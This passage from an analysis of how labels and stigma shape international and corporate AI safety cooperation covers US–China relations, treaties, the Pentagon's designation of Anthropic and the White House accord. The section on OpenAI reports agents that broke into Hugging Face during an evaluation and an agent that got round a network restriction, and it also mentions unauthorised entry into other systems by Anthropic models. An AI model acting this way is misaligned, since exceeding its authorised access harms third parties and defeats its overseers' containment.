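The agenda also grew while the accusation stood. By 10 November Bessent expected to share testing methods, and after Shenzhen he added human control of military decisions. If the label limited the agenda, it did not limit it much. Still, it is easy to add topics to an agenda, and a label could narrow cooperation later, when one side asks to see a test result or a training record.

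The third explanation is that the accusation was aimed at companies and left China's standing as a state intact. The wording mostly fits this. The agencies described what firms had done and said only that the government was probably aware of it. That is a much weaker charge than calling the government a rogue, and it does not imply that others should refuse to deal with it. The Commerce Ministry's threat also concerned the treatment of companies.

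China's Foreign Ministry, however, treated the advisory as a smear against China. According to Chen and Li, the agencies had also claimed that distillation strengthened military and cyberattack capabilities that China could use against the United States. The November chip rules also weaken this explanation, because they imposed a material penalty on Chinese computing in general and the presidents still met three days later. If China kept talking despite those rules, it probably would have kept talking even if the September advisory had accused its government.

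Beijing may also have distinguished between the American president and the people around him. The Straits Times reports that officials in Beijing blamed divisions inside the administration for the latest chip restrictions, which gave them a reason to protect the relationship with Trump. On that view, an accusation from security agencies would do less harm than the same words from the president, much as the Libyan talks survived John Bolton's remark. But the distinction is convenient and partly false, since Bessent's department helped to draft the chip restrictions and he had repeated the distillation charge.

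These explanations overlap, and the record is not enough to choose firmly between them. Evidence that the label narrowed the agreement is limited, and the label's effect on whether anyone reports an accident is unknown.

The case is also a weak test because the accusation concerned intellectual property and access, not a safety norm. Distillation may have safety consequences, since a copy need not keep the original's safeguards, but a company that copies a rival's model might still be careful with its own and honest about accidents. An accusation that China had concealed a dangerous AI incident would call into question the honesty that an incident channel relies on. Washington has not yet made such an accusation and then asked Beijing for warnings, so the September agreement cannot show whether the channel would keep working after one.

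### Safety work that rivals could share

How much a label matters depends partly on what the two sides are trying to do together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, April 2025) sorts technical work by how dangerous it would be to share with a rival. Joint research might advance dangerous capabilities, for everyone or for the rival in particular. It might expose sensitive information, such as how a company trains its models or where its systems are weak. It might also let the rival do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

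"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" considers four kinds of work: verification mechanisms, protocols and best practices, shared research infrastructure, and evaluations of what models can do. It concludes that the first two may be suitable for rivals to work on together.

Verification mechanisms are ways of checking a claim without trusting the person who makes it. A government might want to confirm that a data centre is not training a model above an agreed size, without seeing the model. Both sides gain if the method is sound, and they can design it together without either revealing a working system. Unusually, distrust makes this research more valuable, because a government that believes the other side's developers are malicious has more use for a reliable way to check on them than one that takes them at their word.

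Protocols are agreed procedures, such as those for running a test safely or reporting an incident. They can leave out the technical details of any model. Bessent's proposed exchange of "best practices" for testing would fall into this category if the two sides described their procedures without sharing their test questions or results.

Evaluations are more awkward to cooperate on. To test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, testers have to know which steps are difficult and how to draw the knowledge out of the model. Sharing those methods would help a rival find the same capability. Testing a rival's unreleased model also requires access to it, and the complaint in the September advisory was about unauthorised access. With shared infrastructure, each side would be running software that the other had helped to write, and might worry about hidden flaws in it.

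These judgements concern technical risk. A label doesn't change that risk, but it can change how officials see it. An American official who has read that Chinese firms extract capabilities on an industrial scale may refuse even a harmless exchange of procedures, because any contact now looks like another route to the models. Starting with written protocols would minimise that suspicion. The channel's durability raises a similar problem. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

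### Exclusion without an accusation

China is also missing from the main forum where governments compare methods for testing AI, although it signed the declaration at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten governments and the European Union agreed to work towards a network of national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The network first met in San Francisco that November, and its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

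The founders left China out without declaring that it had broken a norm. Most of them were American allies or partners who already shared sensitive information with each other, and China had no obvious body to send. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, companies and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. This gave China a body to send, but China still did not become a member.

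Defenders of the small network can argue that its members would be less frank with China in the room. Testers who find a way round a model's safeguards need to tell their counterparts how they did it, and they will hesitate if a listener might use the method. A small group can also move quickly. But the network has no direct working relationship with the developers of some very widely used models. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, in which four of the five most used models in early September 2026 were Chinese. Foreign institutes can download and test many of these models without China's help, as American government testers have done with DeepSeek's. But the institutes can't examine the models before release, when a warning would be most useful, and they have no settled way to report their findings to the developer.

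Exclusion has since affected America's allies too. Chen and Li cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and that US export controls had temporarily restricted foreign access to the company's most advanced models. *Global Times* has an interest in portraying American policy as divisive. But if the report is right, Britain lost some access without anyone calling it a violator. Some of China's exclusion may likewise come from a general American wish to keep advanced AI at home, in which case withdrawing the label would not end it.

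At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in the city, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. President Xi Jinping later promoted the proposal at that year's Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea.

China published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which already objected to exclusive groups, in October 2023, before it signed the Bletchley declaration and before the network of institutes existed. That timing makes the apparent parallel with Cuba's turn to the Non-Aligned Movement less convincing. China seems to have wanted a leading role in AI governance whether or not other countries admitted it to their groups. Its exclusion probably made the initiative more attractive to countries that also felt left out, which matters more for the initiative's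 prospects than for its origin.

Rival forums need not prevent states from cooperating elsewhere. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in the UN General Assembly, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop the technology. Neither resolution was binding. The danger of separate forums is that they may settle technical details differently. If each group defines a serious incident in its own way, two governments could receive the same alert and disagree about whether it requires a response.

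### Outsiders and violators in proposed treaties

A treaty on AI would have to specify how its members treat states that stay out and states that join but cheat. Only the states that cheat have broken a promise, though the two groups are easy to confuse.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the one broad AI treaty that governments have negotiated. It does not penalise states that stay out. But a country outside the Council that took no part in the negotiations, such as China, can join only if the parties invite it unanimously, so a single party could keep it out for reasons unrelated to that country's conduct.

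Proposals for stricter agreements put more pressure on outsiders. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues suggest an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. Inspectors would check whether a country's rules for AI developers met an agreed standard and whether the country enforced them. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries specialised chips. The design borrows from the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force. Like the Task Force's first blacklist, it has the advantage of a published standard that a country could meet.

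In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and prevent non-members from undercutting these commitments. Much of the members' leverage would come from controlling the supply of advanced chips. Sharing the benefits would give outsiders a reason to want good relations with the group. But the allies would write the first rules, so a latecomer such as China would have to accept standards set by its competitors.

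The harshest treatment appears in a draft agreement published in 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. It assumes a coalition, led jointly by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs and track chips. If any state, member or not, pursued dangerous AI development, the others could respond with economic pressure and, as a last resort, sabotage or force. Because these measures respond to an activity, a state could in principle end them by stopping the activity and letting inspectors confirm that it had stopped. But a government threatened with attack might reasonably ask for more assurance, as Libya and North Korea did.

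Existing treaties contain better models for lifting penalties when a state complies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members can suspend a violator's rights until it takes the steps needed to comply. They suspended Syria's vote in April 2021, after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. Syria remained a member with all its obligations, so inspectors kept their legal claim to access. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade in controlled chemicals with states that have not joined, but lets members exempt any non-member they find in full compliance. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let a state avoid penalties by complying with its rules, even if the state's politics made joining impossible.

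If such a clause gives outsiders nearly everything that members have, fewer states will accept the duties of membership. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that control exports of nuclear technology, allowed civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. India had promised to put its civilian reactors under inspection and tighten its export controls. Critics objected that India had received a main benefit of the treaty without giving up its weapons, and that this was unfair to the states that had.

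### Whether to isolate holdouts

The argument for isolation starts from the fear that outsiders will undercut members. If members slow their developers while an outsider does not, the outsider may take the lead, and the members' companies will demand release from the rules. Denying the outsider chips, customers and research ties reduces what it can gain by staying out. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a political version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure a clear advantage in AI, offer its benefits to more and more countries, and so isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off accepting the same bargain.

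That works only if the coalition controls enough of the trade in AI and chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a state gains 4 by staying outside a treaty and would lose 10 if the whole world stopped trading with it in these goods. If the members account for a share *m* of that trade, the state does better to join when 10*m* is greater than 4, so the coalition needs more than 40 percent. If the state then develops its own chips and would lose only 5 from a complete cut-off, the coalition needs more than 80 percent. If the loss falls below 4, the state does better to stay out even when every other state is in the coalition.

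China seems to be moving slowly in that direction. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, while they tried to build up their own suppliers, which he thought were many years behind (quoted in TechRadar). If he is right, the pressure from isolation will weaken over time. That could be a reason to use the pressure soon, or equally a reason to offer to ease it in a bargain while it is still effective, as Washington did with Libya when support for the sanctions was failing.

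The calculation also assumes that joining ends a state's isolation. The state has reason to doubt this if the treaty's members describe it as malicious by nature.

Opponents of isolating non-members argue that members would lose contacts they need in an emergency. An excluded country's laboratories can still have accidents, and an AI agent that escaped from one could spread to member countries. Members would want to hear about it within hours, but they would have cut most of their contacts with the officials who could warn them. The case against isolation is therefore strong for incident warnings, because a warning channel takes little effort to maintain and is most valuable with the countries members trust least. The case is weaker for access to advanced chips or unreleased models, which an outsider could use to win the race that the treaty is meant to restrain. A treaty could deny non-members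 that access and still share incident warnings with them.

The United States has sometimes been the holdout in AI diplomacy, although supporters of isolation usually expect it to be China. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, while the United States and Britain declined. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reports. If other governments agreed on binding rules in the next few years, the first state outside them could well be the United States, which controls most of the chips, and the members would have few means of isolating it.

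## Labels on AI developers and their part in safety rules

Unlike a government, which can refuse to sign a treaty, a company has to obey the law wherever it does business. The US government gained more means of compelling AI developers in late 2026. The Justice Department formed an AI task force in November, and on 3 December it announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge the internal controls of firms that build or use AI, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). Democrats also won both houses of Congress in November, and incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

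A regulator can force a company to hand over an incident report even if a label has offended it, but nobody can force an offended government to do the same. Legal force works best when the regulator knows what to ask for. It is much less useful for uncovering an engineer's early suspicion that a model is evading its tests, and a label could still make that engineer keep quiet.

Companies also answer to customers, investors and staff, who can quickly switch to a competitor, sell their shares or resign. But a company can take its accuser to court, and in August 2026 a US judge struck down a government label on an AI developer.

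### Stigma from an event and stigma from what a firm is

In *Organizational Stigma*, Hudson, Patterson and Dong (2025) describe stigma as dependent on the audience, because an organisation's audiences differ in what they condemn. Hudson (2008) distinguished event stigma, which follows an unusual episode such as an accident or a bankruptcy, from core stigma, which attaches to what an organisation routinely does, such as making cluster bombs.

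A company can recover from event stigma by explaining what went wrong, repairing the damage and replacing the people responsible. It can't escape core stigma without giving up its main business, so it has more reason to look for customers and suppliers who don't mind. Reintegrative shaming is therefore much easier when the stigma comes from an event.

An event can also draw on core stigma. *Counter-Stigmatization in the Digital Age* (2026) follows a sex-technology start-up after a major technology trade show withdrew the company's innovation award. The episode matches a 2019 dispute in which the organisers of CES took back an award from the start-up Lora DiCarlo, and Lora DiCarlo's founder publicly accused them of bias against women. The organisers returned the award four months later and changed their rules for the next show.

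The withdrawal of the award was a single event that drew on long-standing disapproval of sex products. The founder then used it to condemn the trade show as an institution. The study argues that digital media allow a weaker organisation to turn stigma back on a powerful accuser in this way, and that emotions drive the process. One successful reversal can't show how often this works, but it suggests that accusers are vulnerable when their own rules look arbitrary.

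Both kinds of stigma appear in disputes over AI. OpenAI faced criticism over an attack by its agents, while the September advisory treated copying as central to how the Chinese developers work. Some campaigners want to attach core stigma to every company that builds the most advanced models.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI said it found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

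Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other.

OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It announced a much wider pause in September, after an agent in training got round a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the public release of a new model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

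This looks like stigma recognition, since OpenAI admitted what had happened, let outsiders examine it and accepted some delay to its products. But the victim had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. OpenAI also had reasons to pause apart from its reputation, because its agents had shown they could get out. Federal regulators were investigating the industry too, and Axios reported that they had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

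OpenAI may also have found it easier to cooperate because its critics could point to a particular failure, and a company can admit that its test environment was insecure without accepting that the company itself should not exist.

Other developers reported similar failures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* counts four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and mentions a testing incident at Meta. Criticism of OpenAI evidently did not stop these companies from disclosing some incidents. It may have prompted them to search their own records, or made an admission less damaging because they would not be the only ones making one. Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents they have not disclosed.

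### Meta and the European code

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers comply with its AI Act. The code's safety chapter asks developers of the most advanced models to write down how they will manage severe risks, assess those risks before release, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went beyond the law.

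The European Commission published the names of the code's signatories, which made Meta's absence conspicuous but was much milder than calling the company malicious. Meta still had to comply with the Act, and the Commission said that companies that hadn't signed the code would have to show their compliance by other means and could expect more requests for information.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. This weakens the idea that companies refuse a code because they reject safety rules. But Meta could also have signed only the safety chapter, and it chose not to.

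Fourteen months later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety. He called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he also stressed that the public must be confident the technology works as intended. Meta was therefore still willing to join some common rules after the criticism over the European code. But the accord does not require Meta to report anything to a regulator, so Meta may have preferred it because it was less demanding.

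### Anthropic as a "supply chain risk"

The Defense Department applied a formal label to Anthropic because the company would not remove restrictions it considered necessary for safety. Anthropic held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

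In September 2025, the Defense Department insisted on using Claude, Anthropic's model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says in a court petition that it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain.

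In early March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The Defense Department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

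#### Two laws and two rulings

The laws define a supply chain risk differently, and one concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under that law, calling it "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. An internal department memo had cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason to raise its risk level.

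The other law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under that law. It held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive does not matter. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

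Under the appeals court's reading of the law, the designation is more a finding about what Anthropic can do to its software than a judgement of its character. Few people outside the courtroom will notice that difference, because the government uses the same words for suspected agents of foreign powers.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Samuel Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

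The designation stood in the meantime. It covers Defense Department work but does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

#### What the label changed

Contractors may now have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report that use and stop it if the department tells them to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed that figure. Even so, Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November,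 and they closed that day 17 percent above the offer price.

Anthropic kept its two restrictions and continued to work with the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that, after the designation, the government continued to use a version of Claude made for it. Four days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the White House accord alongside the president who had announced the company's removal. Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by its models while the designation was in force. The label therefore did not stop the company from publicly reporting incidents or joining common rules.

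Anthropic's response was stigma rejection, because it denied being an untrustworthy supplier and never argued that the military should accept such suppliers. Unlike Austria and Cuba, it could contest its label in court, and a company trying to win a lawsuit has good reason to appear cooperative.

Outsiders disagreed about the label. The former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians asked the full court to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

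The use of those statements could do lasting harm to safety cooperation. The appeals court also gave weight to concerns Anthropic had expressed about the department's "AI-first" strategy. Another developer could reasonably conclude that if it warns about its own technology, an opponent will later quote the warning in court. It might still report an incident it could not hide, but say less about dangers that had not yet caused harm.

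### The Chinese developers' promises

Several of the Chinese companies accused of distillation had already made safety commitments. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising that before the next summit it would publish a framework for managing severe risks. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu were among 17 Chinese companies that signed a Chinese industry alliance's commitments on safety teams, testing and openness about risks.

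American accusations against some of these firms began more than a year and a half before the September 2026 advisory. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu on national security grounds, and OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models.

Zhipu did not publish its framework before the Paris summit that February. The French developer Mistral, which had signed the same commitments, also missed the deadline. The United States had restricted exports to Zhipu only weeks earlier but had not restricted exports to Mistral, so the restrictions may not explain Zhipu's delay.

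DeepSeek became somewhat more open later that year. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model. DeepSeek had added details about the model's safety and training data in response to reviewers' comments. It also told the reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. The reviewers asked specific questions and could offer DeepSeek publication in a leading journal, which it wanted, while American officials offered it nothing comparable.

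The earlier record shows that an accused developer may still publish safety information, but it can't show the effect of the harsher language used in 2026. Three months is also too short to expect changes in written commitments, especially those the companies made to a Chinese body. An effect would probably appear first in the companies' dealings with foreigners. Researchers could check whether the six companies still reply when foreign testers report a flaw, and whether their engineers still attend international safety workshops. The best comparison would be with Chinese developers the advisory did not name.

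### Criticised firms and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document has one page of text and one page of signatures. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole process.

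The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). It also carries no penalties, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises some of its terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding.

Three of the six signatories had recently disclosed incidents involving their models, and the Pentagon had labelled one of those three a security risk. So criticised firms do still join common rules. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the event without signing, but this is weak evidence that criticism pushes companies to join, because the accord is meant for developers of frontier models and the White House may not have asked their companies to sign.

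Signing also required very little of the companies. They had reasons to sign regardless of any label, including good relations with a president who can grant or withhold contracts and export licences. The Pentagon did not reward Anthropic for signing, but the company may have hoped that it would help restore its standing, in which case the label encouraged it to join.

The accord could become more demanding. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter argue in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually change what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A developer without an outside auditor might then find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

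On 3 December, administration officials met representatives of the signatories and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January deadline.

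Meeting these deadlines will be better evidence of cooperation than the signatures. But a company could meet all of them by hiring a friendly auditor who reports only to its own board. A criticised company would show more cooperation by letting its auditor publish unwelcome findings, or by giving them to a government that had labelled it a norm violator.

### What public scorecards have changed

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with catastrophic risks, has graded AI developers in its AI Safety Index since December 2024. A low grade is milder than being labelled a norm violator, because the index compares companies by published criteria and a company can raise its grade by changing what it does. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D.

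Companies have published more about safety since public grading and tracking began, but most of the changes have other likely causes.

| Company | Documented change | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published its policy on employees who raise concerns, October 2024 | Press reports about restrictive agreements for departing staff; the first index came later |
| Meta | Published a framework for severe risks, February 2025 | A promise it made at the Seoul summit |
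| Google | Published safety information on Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 2025, about three weeks after releasing the model | Press criticism and earlier promises |
| xAI | Replaced a draft risk framework with a final one, August 2025 | It had missed its own deadline, and had just signed the safety chapter of the EU code |

Campaigners at the Midas Project had tracked xAI's deadline and publicly announced that the company had missed it. Of the four changes, this is the one that tracking most plausibly helped bring about, because the campaigners named a document and a date. xAI still took about three more months to publish the document.

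All these changes concern documents. A published framework proves that a company has made a promise, but outsiders usually have only the company's word that its staff follow it. Companies can also weaken their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The index also relies partly on companies' questionnaire answers, which outsiders can't always check.

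A company's grade can change even if its conduct doesn't. Zhipu received a D in December 2024, an F in July 2025 and a D again in December 2025, while the institute was revising its criteria and adding companies. In both 2025 editions, no company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than humans. Public comparison seems to have led companies to produce documents more easily than it has changed how they approach the hardest problems.

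### Whether to stigmatise frontier AI work

Some AI safety advocates consider grades far too mild. They want the public to regard building frontier AI as shameful, and the people who do it as wrongdoers. Their argument has five premises:

1. Frontier developers knowingly expose everyone to a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. People won't believe a warning about such a danger if the speaker refuses to condemn those responsible.
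3. Condemnation makes the work more expensive, because employees, investors and business partners stay away.
4. It also builds a norm against the work faster than legislators could pass a law.
5. Gentler methods have failed, including private persuasion and sending safety-minded people to work inside the companies.

Many opponents of this strategy accept that the danger is serious. They object that condemnation cuts off communication with the people best placed to reduce it, polarises the debate, and punishes individuals for breaking a norm that most people don't yet hold.

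The cases offer little support for the idea that a warning must condemn someone to be believed. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack focused on what the agents had done, and news organisations around the world still covered it. The survey experiments described earlier suggest that an audience's trust in the accuser matters a good deal. Harsh language could reduce that trust if it makes researchers sound like campaigners.

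Stigma may make the work more expensive, depending on who accepts it. In a 2015 study of the arms industry, Rodolphe Durand and Jean-Philippe Vergne found that media attacks made companies more likely to sell off their arms businesses. But others bought those businesses, so the work could continue. The Pentagon's label carried legal penalties and, by Anthropic's account, lost the company a lot of business, yet investors still gave it $81.3 billion. Campaigners can't impose such penalties, and they would have to persuade investors who expect very large profits.

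Employees are probably easier to influence. AI researchers are used to prestige and can find other well-paid work. But the most conscientious may leave first. Suppose 30 of a laboratory's 100 researchers would speak up about a dangerous test result. If stigma drives away 15 of them and 10 of the others, only 15 of the remaining 75 would speak up, a fall from 30 percent to 20 percent. Campaigners might still accept that if slowing the work matters more to them than making it safer.

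It is also uncertain whether condemnation builds a norm. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters in November 2026 said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. These voters are a large potential audience for condemnation, but someone who is angry about a nearby data centre may have no objection to frontier research elsewhere. A label can also be applied when few people share the norm behind it. According to Arnold & Porter, Trump wrote on 8 October that the White House considers anyone who says "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence" to be "the enemy". He named no penalty, and many people still say "artificial intelligence".

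Another obstacle is that critics can condemn a developer for opposite reasons. The Pentagon stigmatised Anthropic for restricting its model too much, while some campaigners condemn it for building the model at all. Giving in to either would make Anthropic look worse to the other. Labels worked in the media model because safer products were rewarded. Stigmatising all frontier work would remove that reward, since careful developers would be condemned as much as careless ones.

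The developers' conduct in 2026 is relevant to the claim that gentler methods have failed. They accepted outside investigators and pauses, and promised audits, after their systems had attacked other organisations and while regulators were investigating them. This suggests that specific incidents and legal pressure can change what companies do without anyone first persuading the public that their staff are evil, though it does not show that private persuasion works.

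The companies' behaviour gives little support to the opponents' claim that **condemnation closes channels**. Anthropic sued the government and still attended its meetings, and Meta rejected one set of rules and later signed another. But individuals may react differently from organisations, which have lawyers and commercial interests. When participants in an online argument over this strategy discussed a Nazi official as an example of evil, an alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that such comparisons did not motivate him to talk to people who held those views. He is only one person, but he works on the problem the campaigners care about, and no law could force him to share his doubts with them.

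The Anthropic litigation gives some support to the fear of polarisation, because a think tank aligned with the president defended his administration's label. But the division was not simply partisan, since the judge who dissented in Anthropic's favour was also nominated by a Republican president.

The objection that campaigners condemn people before a norm is widely shared is stronger against some accusations than others. There is no general agreement that building frontier AI is wrong, but far more people would agree that a company should not hide an accident or play down a risk it takes seriously in private. Campaigners who stigmatised concealment could expect support from outside their movement, including from many employees of the companies. They would also encourage developers to report incidents, whereas developers get no credit for reporting if campaigners stigmatise all frontier work.

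Some opponents of labelling would accept very harsh criticism of the work as long as campaigners do not call the people doing it evil. Someone told that their project is indefensible can still change the project or leave for another job. If a campaigner wrongly calls a person evil, the damage may be hard to undo.

Some who favour stigma would accept employees who resign, reveal what the company has been doing and join the campaign against it. This could produce valuable whistleblowers, but it offers nothing to the engineers who stay, even though they will be the first to know when a model does something dangerous.
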